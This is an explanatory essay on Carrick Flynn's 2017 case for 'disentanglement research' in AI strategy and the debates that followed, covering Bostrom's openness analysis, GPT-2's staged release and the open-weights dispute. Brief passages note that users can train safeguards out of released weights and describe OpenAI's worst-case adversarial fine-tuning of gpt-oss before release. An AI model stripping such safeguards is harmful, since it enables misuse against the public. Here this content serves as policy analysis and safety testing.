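# Disentanglement research and the claim that early AI strategy lacked well-posed questions

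## What was claimed in 2017

Disentanglement research turns vague, interlocking worries into defined concepts and questions that other people can study. The name dates from September 2017 and comes from the small group of people then asking how the world should prepare for AI far more capable than any that existed. Carrick Flynn (2017) argued in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* that this group was short of well-posed questions, that only a few gifted researchers could supply them, and that most practical policy work should wait until they had. He posted the piece on 27 September on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good.

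Flynn worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Oxford research group that Nick Bostrom led until it closed in 2024. Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in 2025, was the field's main early funder. 80,000 Hours, which advised people who wanted careers that do good, had already published Miles Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* when Flynn wrote. Brundage, also a researcher at FHI, estimated that less than 10% of work on AI policy dealt with highly capable future systems, with the rest on matters like driverless cars and drones. His "nearly comprehensive" list of places doing serious long-term work has eight entries, even after later updates, and several are AI companies or general think tanks with one relevant programme.

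By 2017, Flynn had been FHI's main recruiter for over a year and was managing its AI strategy programme. He had arrived about two years earlier on a three-week contract as an office manager. He later became founding assistant director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began within FHI, and then a research fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that opened in 2019, according to Brookings' *Carrick Flynn*.

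### The terms

Flynn distinguished AI strategy research from AI policy implementation. Strategy research is the study of how humanity can best navigate the move to a world with advanced AI, especially transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Policy implementation is the work in governments, companies and campaigns to get chosen policies adopted and carried out, including lobbying, negotiating and allocating funds.

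Disentanglement research is a method, like quantitative research, and can be used in any field where people have yet to agree on the core concepts, questions and methods. Flynn called it a "squishy made-up term" and meant to use it in only one post. His model of someone good at it was Bostrom. The LessWrong copy of *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* includes an image, missing from the Forum copy, of picking at the knots in "an enormous ball of fuzz". Helen Toner, who later helped to build CSET, gave a crisper definition: "structuring concrete agendas out of an amorphous blob of worries".

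Readers still had trouble picturing disentanglement research. One commenter searched the websites of FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for the word, found nothing, and asked for three examples and a list of open questions. Another asked which established discipline came closest, and someone replied with analytic philosophy done really well, along with Thomas Schelling's work on nuclear security and Ronald Coase's in economics. Flynn had already included help from two colleagues, Jade Leung and Ben Garfinkel, in an endnote. Leung described a finished piece as possibly a model of one part of the field, showing its components, variables and the links between them, or a future scenario broken into hypotheses that don't overlap and together cover every possibility. Garfinkel offered a question that seemed to need the skill: what are the plausible scenarios of AI development,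 and how do their policy implications differ?

The Effective Altruism Forum has a page called *Disentanglement research* that collects writing on the subject and still uses Flynn's wording. The posts listed there deal with nuclear security, biosecurity and institutional decision-making as well as AI.

### The argument

Flynn began by asking whether advanced AI would leave power with one actor or many, by what technical route it would arrive, how arms races start and what damps them, and how openly researchers should publish. He called these questions "enormous, entangled, under-defined" and placed them outside most existing research traditions. They are hard partly because none of them can be settled alone. Flynn gave strict liability for AI accidents as an example of a policy on which nobody could yet advise. A lawyer can work out how such a rule would operate, but can't look up which developers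 it would slow down or whether slowing them would make the transition safer, and whether the rule is a good idea depends on both.

Flynn argued that when someone gifted disentangles part of the problem, tractable questions appear that ordinary researchers can study. Their answers would give strategic direction, which would lead to concrete recommendations, and then, he wrote, "the floodgates" would open for AI policy implementation. A single success could therefore create work for dozens or hundreds of other people. His evidence covers only the start of this sequence. Bostrom and others had sketched the considerations around advanced AI, and their work had produced researchable questions. Flynn presented the later steps as things he strongly believed or thought should follow.

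Flynn thought people should hold back from proposing concrete policy until the chain had run. He reported a "wide consensus in the community" on this and gave two reasons. The first was path dependence. A legislature that has just passed a law after a lobbying campaign will not readily pass its opposite, and starting an arms race is much easier than stopping one. The second was what later writers call sign uncertainty, not knowing whether achieving a goal would do good or harm overall. Flynn had heard thoughtful people make at least minimally plausible cases that openness, antitrust law, government regulation and campaigns against autonomous weapons might be bad, and that invasive surveillance, corporate concentration and weaker cyber security might be good. Nobody held these positions firmly, and he found all of them counter-intuitive. But if such arguments could not be dismissed, the usual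 rules of thumb about good policy could not be trusted. The field also had to look for crucial considerations, which are facts or arguments that would overturn a plan rather than adjust it.

Flynn allowed a few exceptions. Three recommendations to governments seemed robust to him: fund safety research, commit to the principle that AI should serve the common good, and avoid arms races. He tentatively added a fourth, which was to fund joint intergovernmental research projects in fairly neutral countries, with open membership. Even this short list met resistance from people who read his drafts. One reviewer flagged it as potentially controversial, and Brundage pointed out that a big new project might leak information and politicise the issue. Governments could instead subsidise existing developers who opened themselves to inspection, which would have its own advantages and drawbacks. The exchange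 gives Flynn's case some support, because it suggests that people agree on avoiding an arms race but disagree once someone proposes a way to do it.

Flynn thought disentangling took a rare aptitude, like one for languages or mechanics, that was only loosely related to other talents. He had tried it and failed, and had watched cleverer people struggle. He could recognise when somebody had done it well but had no idea how they did it, and his advice to a beginner was to read around, find a topic and "do magic". The only good predictor of success he knew of was having done it before.

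The field had a second, smaller shortage of institutions and people to run them. FHI alone needed to fill four operations posts within months. One reviewer noticed that each shortage made the other harder to fix, because the field needed new institutions to house the research but could not know which ones to build until the research had answered more of the basic questions. Flynn also wanted experts in Chinese politics, international relations, defence, forecasting, law and quantitative social science, though he ranked that need below disentanglement.

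He thought everyone else should prepare, because there might be only "a very narrow window of time" for a massive mobilisation of talent, depending on how slowly the questions were disentangled and how quickly AI developed. He advised them to build career capital (skills, credentials and contacts that make a person more useful later) and to seek positions of influence, above all in the US federal government.

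Five claims in this argument can be tested against what happened afterwards:

1. The lack of well-posed questions was the main obstacle to progress.
2. Sorting those questions out would open up policy work.
3. Until then, most policy work should wait.
4. The skill of sorting them is rare, and others can recognise it only from finished work.
5. The time for action might be short and might come suddenly.

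Some of these claims could be true and others false. A field can be confused about its basic questions (claim 1) while policy responds to something else, such as a scandal or a rival country's plans, in which case clearing up the confusion would not make further progress possible. Claim 3 requires the first two claims, and also requires early mistakes to be hard to reverse and good opportunities to last. Claim 5 is in tension with claim 3, because if the window for action is short, a person who waits for clarity may get it too late. Flynn's answer was to have people in place and push once the direction was known, which works only if clarity comes before the window closes.

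The Forum copy of the post is now marked "(No longer endorsed)" above its summary, while the LessWrong copy has no such mark. The Forum mark has no date or reason, and no public explanation is known. About three years after publication, a commenter asked Flynn for an update on the state of disentanglement and of jobs in the field, but no reply is visible. The mark applies to the whole post, so readers cannot tell from it which of the five claims, if any, Flynn stopped endorsing. He might have changed his mind about the diagnosis, or might only have thought the career advice was out of date, and the mark is not evidence for either.

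### Where 80,000 Hours agreed and differed

In his guide, Brundage also thought there was little worth lobbying for in 2017. He saw more long-term value in strategic analysis and in developing feasible solutions than in advocacy, "given the limited set of good proposals currently available to promote". He considered long-term policy a better place to contribute than short-term policy because it was less developed as a subject.

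He differs from Flynn on how well defined the questions were. The guide has a section headed "Concrete questions in AI policy we need to answer", with dozens of them. They include how likely AI is to find software vulnerabilities more cheaply and reliably than people do, and what signs would show this; whether governments should subsidise computing power for institutions that hold sensitive data, if those institutions are in a computing race with hackers; and which kinds of autonomous weapon armies will use for air support, and which for house-to-house fighting. A specialist could have started on any of these immediately. Others on the list are as tangled as Flynn's, such as how to encourage "a cooperative spirit" among developers, or whether limiting autonomous weapons is desirable on the whole. The list therefore supports a weaker version of claim 1, that there was plenty of defined work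 to do in 2017 but the questions that determine which direction to push policy were still poorly defined.

Brundage was also less inclined to postpone practical work. He wanted answers urgently, partly because solutions could take a long time to implement and partly because some questions are easier to deal with before interests become entrenched. He recommended short-term policy work as training and thought some of its tools might also apply to more powerful systems. He called jobs implementing policy "hugely influential" and thought they should go to people who understood the issues, though he too could not say where the best such job would be.

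80,000 Hours later adopted Flynn's diagnosis. In a career review that was still circulating around the end of 2021, it wrote that the key questions "have not been formalised", and that disentanglement research was therefore needed before other researchers could make progress. Brundage and Flynn were colleagues, Brundage had commented on Flynn's draft, and the review borrowed Flynn's term. All three statements therefore come from one small circle, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if outsiders had reached the same view.

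### The objections

Some of the resistance came from inside that circle. Twelve people commented on Flynn's drafts, and he recorded in his sixth endnote that none of them seemed to deny that disentanglement was a real type of research, but some questioned how important or central it was. He wrote that the disagreement was about how many concrete, well-defined questions remained unanswered, how much clarity the answers would bring, and whether the next researcher would do more good by answering existing questions or by producing new ones. He did not try to settle it, and nobody on either side had a count of the available questions. Another reader of the draft thought his sample of important questions was a poor one. Flynn replied that the questions were "absolutely among the most important", though the reader might be right.

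Leung's objection is more serious than its place in an endnote suggests. Flynn had divided the work into strategy research, which sets direction, and implementation, which Leung took to mean alliances and negotiations. She asked where policy research fit, since somebody has to survey and analyse the mechanisms for carrying out a strategy before anyone can implement it. Flynn agreed that this was an important gap in his terms. He had also quoted a draft by Allan Dafoe that would have filled it. Dafoe split the field into four clusters and compared them to building a city: the price and strength of steel (the technical landscape), the quarrels of developers and residents (politics), the ideal master plan (governance) and the drafting of actual policies.

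Claim 3 looks less convincing once the missing layer is included. The case for holding back is that laws and races are hard to undo, but a memo comparing three licensing schemes binds nobody and can be discarded. Flynn's summary puts "concrete policy research" on hold along with implementation, yet the path-dependence argument does not justify delaying the research. He could still say that policy research done without direction will probably be wasted, but that is a much weaker objection than the warning that early action may lock in harm.

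The fullest case against waiting appears in *All of klevanoff's Comments + Replies*, by a Forum user who agreed with most of the post and claimed an inside view of policymaking. Klevanoff argued that much of AI strategy consists of wicked problems, which have no agreed formulation or final solution, so confidence in any recommendation will stay fairly low however long the research goes on. Meanwhile, delay does direct harm, as when people die before a city adopts sanitary standards. If early choices shape later ones, those who hold back for the sake of rigour also give the advantage to rivals who care less about it. Advisers who speak early gain influence too, because they get asked again. On this argument, Flynn's premise of path dependence is a reason to avoid leaving the first move to somebody else, as well as a reason to avoid bad first moves.

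klevanoff had current events to point to. China had issued a national AI strategy a few months before, Vladimir Putin had spoken that month about AI's strategic importance, and the Center for a New American Security in Washington was hiring for a new AI programme. Inaction would not leave a blank, on this view: "it will mean the implementation of less considered policy". Early movers could also introduce policymakers to AI as a safety matter before others introduced it as a military one, could get outside critics to improve their proposals, and could make their mistakes while mistakes were still cheap. The comment stops short of a call for immediate action and asks only how much uncertainty is tolerable. No rebuttal appears in the thread. Another commenter proposed a compromise in which people interested in general AI would work on the policy of narrow AI (job losses, for instance), build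 reputations there, and stay in touch with the disentanglers.

Another commenter, who had experience of the medical establishment, doubted the method Leung had suggested for AI, which was to draw up a set of mutually exclusive and jointly exhaustive hypotheses. If ten smart effective altruists did this for the medical establishment, the commenter argued, they would "hallucinate some nonsense" that somebody with years in the domain could refute in minutes. AI strategy depends on governments, companies and academic communities, which are similarly complicated institutions. If people learn about such institutions from inside, then operational experience is what the field lacks. Flynn had already partly answered this in the post, since his list of wanted experts includes people who have worked at a high level in policy, diplomacy and defence. Flynn and the commenter would both have sent people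 into government, but Flynn would have had them wait there for direction, rather than find out what the direction should be, as the commenter wanted.

One reader asked whether the bottleneck would ever be resolved, and whether disentanglement, even if it succeeded, would make policy goals clear enough to act on. The reader suggested that foreseeing every pitfall of a policy may be as hopeless as foreseeing every pitfall of an AI system's design, but that policy errors are easier to correct, so it might be wiser to "start iterating and create feedback loops". The post does not say how anyone would know that the strategic picture had become clear, and without such a test, a recommendation to wait for clarity is open-ended.

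In another comment, a reader asked why nobody set a test for disentanglement if good work is easy to recognise once finished. Bostrom could write an under-defined question, applicants could spend an afternoon on a page or two, and the quality of most answers would be clear within a paragraph. Instead, the post told readers that they probably lacked the talent and then invited them to try. Flynn's evidence for claim 4 was that he had tried and failed, and had watched cleverer people struggle. Very few people worked in the field full-time, so these failures do not show whether the aptitude is rare or whether hardly anyone had yet had time to learn the skill.

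### Does the answer depend on a field's age?

Two years later, the research organisation Convergence Analysis generalised the diagnosis. In *A case for strategy research*, Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson (2019) wrote about existential risk as a whole, meaning the risk of catastrophes that would destroy humanity's future. AI is one source of that risk. They divided research into three levels. Values research is about what to aim for, strategy research is about how best to reach a high-level goal, and tactics research is about how to carry out a given plan.

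In Rozendal and colleagues' model, the total value produced at each level of research follows an S-curve as the field matures. Growth is slow at first because people are still unsure about the level above and because the problems are "messy, entangled, and vague". Disentanglement is the remedy for the second difficulty. Growth then speeds up as each good piece of research raises several new questions worth asking. The curve finally flattens because researchers have solved the big questions or found them intractable, and the next hour of work does more good one level down. Someone choosing a project should care about the slope of the curve, which is small at both ends and large in the middle. Their rule of thumb was therefore to work at the highest level that is still sensitive to new information, which they took to be strategy.

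They also described what the end of the process would look like, which Flynn had not done. A field with strategic clarity would know who the relevant actors are, what actions are available, how the future might unfold from those actions, which sequences of actions make good plans, and how to rank the plans. It would also know that it had missed no important consideration. By that standard, the field in 2019 had "only a basic understanding" of every item. The standard is demanding, and a field can never be confident that it has met the last requirement. They did not argue that all other work should stop. Their model is about where the next unit of effort should go, and they wanted some effort spent on tactics and even on implementation. They named conditions that would favour acting at once: AI might arrive soon, usable knowledge might already exist while too few people were willing to act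 on it, or other actors might be about to do something hard to reverse, such as adopting a premature national AI policy.

The curve is an illustration with no measurements behind it, and slow progress alone doesn't show which end of it a field is on. A field that produces few results may be in the early phase, where it needs more disentangling, or in the late phase, where the remaining questions are intractable and more effort is wasted. A commenter on the Forum version of the article argued for the second reading. He reasoned that if strategy research were still valuable at the margin, one ought to be able to point to more specific valuable results from the previous five years, given the resources that FHI and others had put in. He thought effective altruists had mostly exhausted what research in this area could achieve without data or contact with tactics. He expected more from humbler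 work, such as collecting better data on AI spending, listing capability milestones for forecasters, or interviewing US officials about how they understood the technology. He acknowledged that people he respected disagreed.

Kristoffersson conceded that strategy research with no data was useless, but argued that a little data could support a lot of it, and that the idea of existential risk had come from this type of research. The commenter replied that the two of them were making different predictions, and that valuable outputs within the next few years would prove him wrong.

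### When waiting pays

A calculation with invented numbers shows what the disagreement over claim 3 depends on. Suppose a policy is worth +10 if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and the chance that it is good is 0.55. The expected value of acting now is 0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 10 = 1.

Now suppose that research can find the sign first, and is right 90% of the time whether the policy is good or bad. The policymaker goes ahead only if the research comes out in favour. A good policy then passes with probability 0.55 × 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.45 × 0.1, so the expected value is 4.95 − 0.45 = 4.5. This is much higher than 1, and the gain comes almost entirely from avoiding bad policies. But the opportunity may close during the research. If it closes with probability *q*, and a lost opportunity is worth nothing, waiting is worth (1 − *q*) × 4.5. This beats acting now as long as *q* is below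 1 − 1/4.5, or about 78%.

If the research is right only 60% of the time, the same calculation gives 3.3 − 1.8 = 1.5, and waiting is better only if the chance of closing is below 33%. At 55% accuracy the gain disappears, because the research is then no more informative to the policymaker than the starting odds.

Two changes account for the objections. klevanoff argued that missing an opportunity is harmful because somebody else will fill the gap with something worse, so the third row of the table below counts it as a loss of 5. The last row assumes that a bad policy can be largely undone, so it counts one as a loss of 2 instead of 10.

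| Case | Value of acting now | Value after research, if the chance remains | Waiting wins if the chance of closing is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research right 90% of the time | 1 | 4.5 | 78% |
| Research right 60% of the time | 1 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 90%, and a missed chance costs 5 | 1 | 4.5 | 37% |
| 90%, and a bad policy costs only 2 | 4.6 | 4.86 | 5% |

Flynn's advice, in the first row, is sound if disentanglement works well, mistakes are permanent and opportunities remain available. It depends heavily on permanence. In the last row, where errors are easy to reverse, even excellent research is hardly worth a delay. This suggests that a single answer for all of AI policy was too coarse, since a funding programme can lapse after a year, unlike a treaty or an arms race. Claim 5, that the window might be narrow, implies a higher *q* and so counts against claim 3. Nobody in the 2017 discussion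 gave a numerical estimate of the research's accuracy or the chance of losing the opportunity. The closest was one commenter's remark that in some policy areas the time for effective action might be as short as one to five years.

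## Bostrom's analysis of openness in AI research

Flynn's readers wanted an example of disentanglement, and one commenter on *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* thought the idea was "itself asking for further disentanglement". A good example already existed in Bostrom's (2016) *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, which took the question of whether AI research should be open and broke it into parts. FHI issued the paper as a technical report, and the journal *Global Policy* published it in May 2017, four months before Flynn's post. Bostrom thanks Flynn for help with several parts of the manuscript, so Flynn knew the work firsthand.

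The question was topical because OpenAI had launched in December 2015 with a promise to spread AI as widely as possible. Elon Musk, one of its founders, thought the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". Within days, Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) responded with a parable. Dr. Good spends years testing an AI before switching it on, and Dr. Amoral does not test his at all. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race, so the only hope is that Dr. Good has a head start, and open-source AI removes that head start. Musk's concern was monopoly and the post's was recklessness, so they reached opposite conclusions about openness.

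### Open about what, and when

Bostrom first distinguished between a developer's openness about its source code, scientific ideas, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He noted that each kind of openness comes in degrees, and that even the most open laboratories of the time could have gone further by putting always-on webcams and microphones in their offices.

Bostrom argued that in the short term, publishing existing work lets more people use it at almost no cost, though the gain is small because so much is public already. In the medium term, which is long enough for new research to reach products, openness also changes the incentive to do research. A company that cannot profit from its ideas may invest less in finding them. But researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, so open laboratories recruit better, and open science avoids duplicated work. Bostrom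 thought that a single laboratory choosing to be more open would plausibly speed up progress. He could not determine whether a law or norm pushing everybody towards openness would speed it up or slow it down. He expected faster progress to do more good than harm over both periods, mainly through economic growth.

The long-term effects of openness are harder to assess. Bostrom judged them by how openness would affect two problems. The control problem is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend, and the political problem is how to get the people whom AI empowers to use it for the common good. Openness could affect both by changing how fast AI develops, how close the race to develop it is, and how involved outsiders are.

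Bostrom gave little weight to openness's effect on the speed of AI development, because a little more openness would change AI's arrival date only modestly. Earlier AI would help people alive today, almost 1% of whom die each year, but would leave less time to prepare.

Racing was the most important consideration in Bostrom's analysis. If all laboratories have the same algorithms, they differ only in data and computing power, and more of them will be close to the front. Suppose that a control method takes six months to build and test once the AI otherwise works. A developer with a year's lead can accept the delay and still finish first, while one with a month's lead would lose first place to somebody less careful. The same problem arises with a safety method that makes the system run a hundred times slower. This makes explicit the mechanism behind the parable's argument, which is that the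 danger comes from the leader's shrinking margin at the end of the race.

A tighter race also makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits, which was Musk's point. But it makes global coordination less likely, and Bostrom thought an uncoordinated world might be unable to protect itself if some future technology made attack much easier than defence. He was sceptical that many AIs would keep one another in check, because AIs built from shared code might have the same flaw, and having many competing humans did little to protect other hominid species.

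Whether openness favours the powerful depends on what is scarce. Open algorithms help whoever can buy the most computers, including governments, if computing power is scarce, but they help small outsiders if ideas are scarce. Bostrom used a simple model to explain the second case. Suppose building an AI requires *k* separate ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate *r* per year. After *y* years, a lone researcher has all of them with probability (1 − e^(−*ry*))^*k*, and a group of *n* researchers has them with probability (1 − e^(−*nry*))^*k*.

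With invented values of *ry* = 0.1 and *n* = 10, the loner has a 9.5% chance of finding any one idea and the group has a 63% chance. If all but one of the ideas are public, the group is 6.6 times as likely to succeed as the loner. If each must find three ideas unaided, the group is about 290 times as likely to succeed. Openness therefore removes most of the advantage that larger groups have under secrecy.

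Bostrom saw the involvement of outsiders as the main benefit of openness. Abilities are tested constantly, so it is easier to fool oneself about a system's safety than about its abilities, and safety work may therefore gain more from independent scrutiny. Outsiders may also care more about safety as a public good. If they know what AI can do and what developers plan, they can prepare, though a government could also use the information to time a takeover of the leading project.

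| Open about | Bostrom's long-term judgement | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Probably harmful near the end of the race, perhaps harmless early on | How far off advanced AI is, and whether a project can close in time |
| Data | Much like code | Privacy, and whether the data have uses beyond one application |
| Safety methods | Good | Whether sharing them gives much else away |
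| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Whether better planning outweighs a fiercer race |
| Goals and governance | Generally good | Whether it builds trust between rivals |

Musk and the parable's author could both have accepted Bostrom's conclusions about openness on safety methods and goals, so his analysis narrowed the dispute without settling it. Bostrom leaned against late openness about code, but only for someone who gives future generations the same weight as people alive now. Someone who gives priority to the living has more reason to want AI soon and its benefits spread widely, and so may favour openness even if it makes the race closer. Research on AI would not resolve that difference, so disentangling a question can lead to a conditional answer rather than the direction Flynn expected.

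The list also omits trained weights, the numbers that a model learns from its data, and weights became the main subject of the later dispute. Bostrom assumed that unequal computing power would still separate developers once their algorithms were public. But a developer who publishes weights also gives away what that computing power produced.

### A plan to close later

Others were drawing some of the same distinctions. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) cited Bostrom's paper and asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed. OpenAI's founders had begun drawing such distinctions even earlier. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a message to Musk, dated 2 January 2016, in which the sender warned that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for safety and linked to the Slate Star Codex post. Internal Tech Emails (2026) identifies the sender as Demis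 Hassabis, co-founder of the rival laboratory DeepMind, who also commented on Bostrom's paper.

Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, replied within the hour that "it will make sense to start being less open" as AI came closer. He wrote that the "open" in the company's name meant everyone should share the benefits, and that sharing the science was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange to argue that its mission had never implied giving away its most advanced systems.

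The founders had distinguished early openness from late openness, and sharing science from sharing benefits, almost certainly without Bostrom's help, since they were answering a blog post. They could have learned the plan's drawback from him. A laboratory that keeps the option of closing cannot use its present openness as a credible promise to share advanced AI later, and that promise was one of the main reasons to favour openness.

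### GPT-2, released in stages

OpenAI put a version of the plan into practice in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could often produce a coherent page after a few tries. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version, but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset because it feared that people would use the model for misleading news, impersonation, spam and automated abuse. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to allow more time for discussion.

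The rest followed over nine months. OpenAI first gave the two smaller sizes as 117 and 345 million parameters and later corrected them.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's report at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Concern about deceptive or abusive text at scale |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a similar system |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
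| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

OpenAI used the time to commission research. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had selected the better GPT-2 samples. In a later survey, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the 774-million-parameter version scored 6.72. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies.

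Detection was disappointing. OpenAI estimated in August that a working detector would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time, while existing ones were right in the low to mid 90s. If one article in a hundred is synthetic and a detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind, then among 10,000 articles it catches 95 fakes and wrongly flags 495 genuine pieces. At 99.9%, it catches nearly all 100 fakes and wrongly flags about ten genuine pieces.

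None of this shows whether withholding the model was right. The lack of visible misuse could mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the delay gave people time to prepare. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not see every threat. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had also released a model in stages, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

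The release resembles the answer in Bostrom's table. The announcement quoted OpenAI's Charter, in which the company expected to publish less over time while sharing more research on safety and policy. There were also personal links. Brundage, who had commented on Bostrom's paper, now worked at OpenAI and helped write the May update, and Dafoe gave feedback on drafts. But the announcement does not mention Bostrom. OpenAI named biotechnology and cybersecurity as its models and worried about misuse by outsiders, whereas Bostrom worried about a race between developers.

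### When publishing helps attackers

Many researchers thought OpenAI should have released everything. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) argued for release because that side had received little thoughtful input. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show that a malicious actor could do the same. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, arguing that defenders need to study such models. Richard Socher of the software company Salesforce first objected that these models were not dangerous, but later argued that they were and should be published for that reason.

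On the other side, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision. It argued that fake media had never been so easy to make, that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth, and that researchers who ignored how others might misuse their models would be unable to sustain progress.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) noticed that both camps had borrowed their ideas from computer security. OpenAI called its policy "responsible disclosure", a term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Its critics replied that secrecy protects nobody. This is often true in software, because attackers can usually find a flaw themselves, and the maker can write a patch within weeks and send it to everyone automatically.

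Shevlane and Dafoe asked when those conditions hold. How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. It most helps those in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. How much it helps defenders depends on whether a fix exists and how easily it spreads. Publishing a design for a uranium centrifuge, for example, does not help defenders build better bunkers. When a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one in 2003, the only complete fix was to replace the locks.

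AI often resembles locks more than software, because the weaknesses it exposes are hard to fix. Criminals had recently used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising others by voice, which is useful and very hard to change. Detectors offer limited help, because an attacker can use them to discard whatever they would catch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than in computer security.

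They also rejected the common excuse that somebody else will publish soon anyway, arguing that researchers should instead ask what rule the whole field ought to follow. OpenAI's reasons for the May release had included the likelihood that others would publish.

This is the closest the openness debate came to Flynn's sequence, in which one person's disentangling gives others a question they can study. Both researchers worked at FHI and cited Bostrom's paper, but on a side point about holding laboratories accountable. They took their subject from the GPT-2 dispute and their main tools from international relations and law. They also left out racing and the wider benefits of science, so their conclusion covers only deliberate misuse.

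### The dispute over open weights

A staged release works only while the developer controls the model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended audits between stages and a neutral board to choose who got early access, so that auditors would not fear losing access after an unflattering report. The next year Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, intending to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

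In September 2023 GovAI published *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues. The paper listed three main benefits of open weights: outside oversight, faster progress and less concentrated control. These are close to Bostrom's three effects, though he had counted two of them largely as dangers. Seger and colleagues agreed that open-sourcing had done more good than harm for most software and AI. They argued that some models likely to appear soon could carry risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits, and that developers should not open-source those, at least at first. Developers cannot take back published weights, and users can train the safeguards out of them. The paper recommended pursuing the same benefits by other means, such as privileged access for researchers.

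Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta published the weights of its Llama models, made the opposite case in July 2024. He argued that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies, and that large institutions with more computing power could use them to check smaller bad actors. Advocates also pointed out that users can run an open model without giving their data to its developer. A restriction in one country would not stop releases from other countries, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed in January 2025 when it published the weights of its reasoning model R1.

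That same July, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restricting them in future. Eight years after Bostrom's report, the official position was still that nobody knew whether the net effect of openness was good or bad. The NTIA advised the government to collect evidence and be ready to act on it. It judged open weights by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add to what closed models and existing technology already make possible. This test is very close to Shevlane and Dafoe's question of what an attacker would have anyway, but researchers at Stanford and Princeton had been developing the idea of marginal risk separately, so the NTIA may not have taken it from Oxford.

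Developers meanwhile found ways to change the models they released. In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It filtered some hazardous material out of the training data. As a test before release, it also trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and judged that the result stayed below its own threshold for high risk. OpenAI looked for the worst case first because it could not take the weights back, whereas in 2019 it had released a small model and watched what people did with it.

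The same month, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues reported in *Deep Ignorance* that models trained on filtered data resisted long attempts to teach them the missing material on biological weapons. The models could still use such information when it was in the prompt, so filtering protects less well against an attacker who already has the right documents.

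## The attempt to sort scenarios of AI risk

Bostrom traced the effects of one policy, openness, in several possible futures, while Ben Garfinkel wanted somebody to sort the futures themselves. In his contribution to the endnotes of *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, Garfinkel described two extremes. AI might improve steadily and piecemeal, as technology did during the Industrial Revolution, or it might jump from roughly its 2017 level to systems that surpass people at nearly everything. He thought the transition would probably resemble neither.

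Garfinkel hoped for a taxonomy that would let people say a policy "would be helpful in scenarios A and B, but not in scenario C", or identify which scenario to steer towards. He also asked how nearer problems, such as autonomous weapons and automated cyberattacks, relate to those of far more capable AI, and whether anyone could study the two separately. Flynn's post had set no test for strategic clarity, but Garfinkel's sentence is at least a partial test, because researchers who can fill in A, B and C for a real policy have learned something a policymaker can use.

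### The takeoff debate

In 2017 the obvious place to look for such a taxonomy was a long debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It took place on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and on stage in June 2011, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky expected one AI to improve itself, within weeks or even hours, until it was far more intelligent than anything else. Hanson expected a gradual change over decades. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares Hanson's view to the way gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways, with many people building on one another's inventions.

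Garfinkel cited this debate as a case of people struggling to tell each other exactly what they meant. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* ran into the same trouble years later, when it searched about 700 pages of the debate for predictions that the following 15 years could confirm or refute. It describes the search as painful and concludes that Hanson probably did a little better, but allows that a tie or a clear win for Hanson is also defensible.

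Readers then disputed the scoring. The author had marked Yudkowsky down for thinking that AI systems would find it hard to share what they had learned, but one commenter gave him the point because developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch. Readers also disagreed about Hanson's probability of doom. One put it below 1%, while another said Hanson gave about a 30% chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI. The confusion is partly because Hanson can regard a future in which AI replaces people as a good one. A reviewer of the post remarked that a prediction "might have been astrology the whole time" if people still argue about how it turned out after its date has passed.

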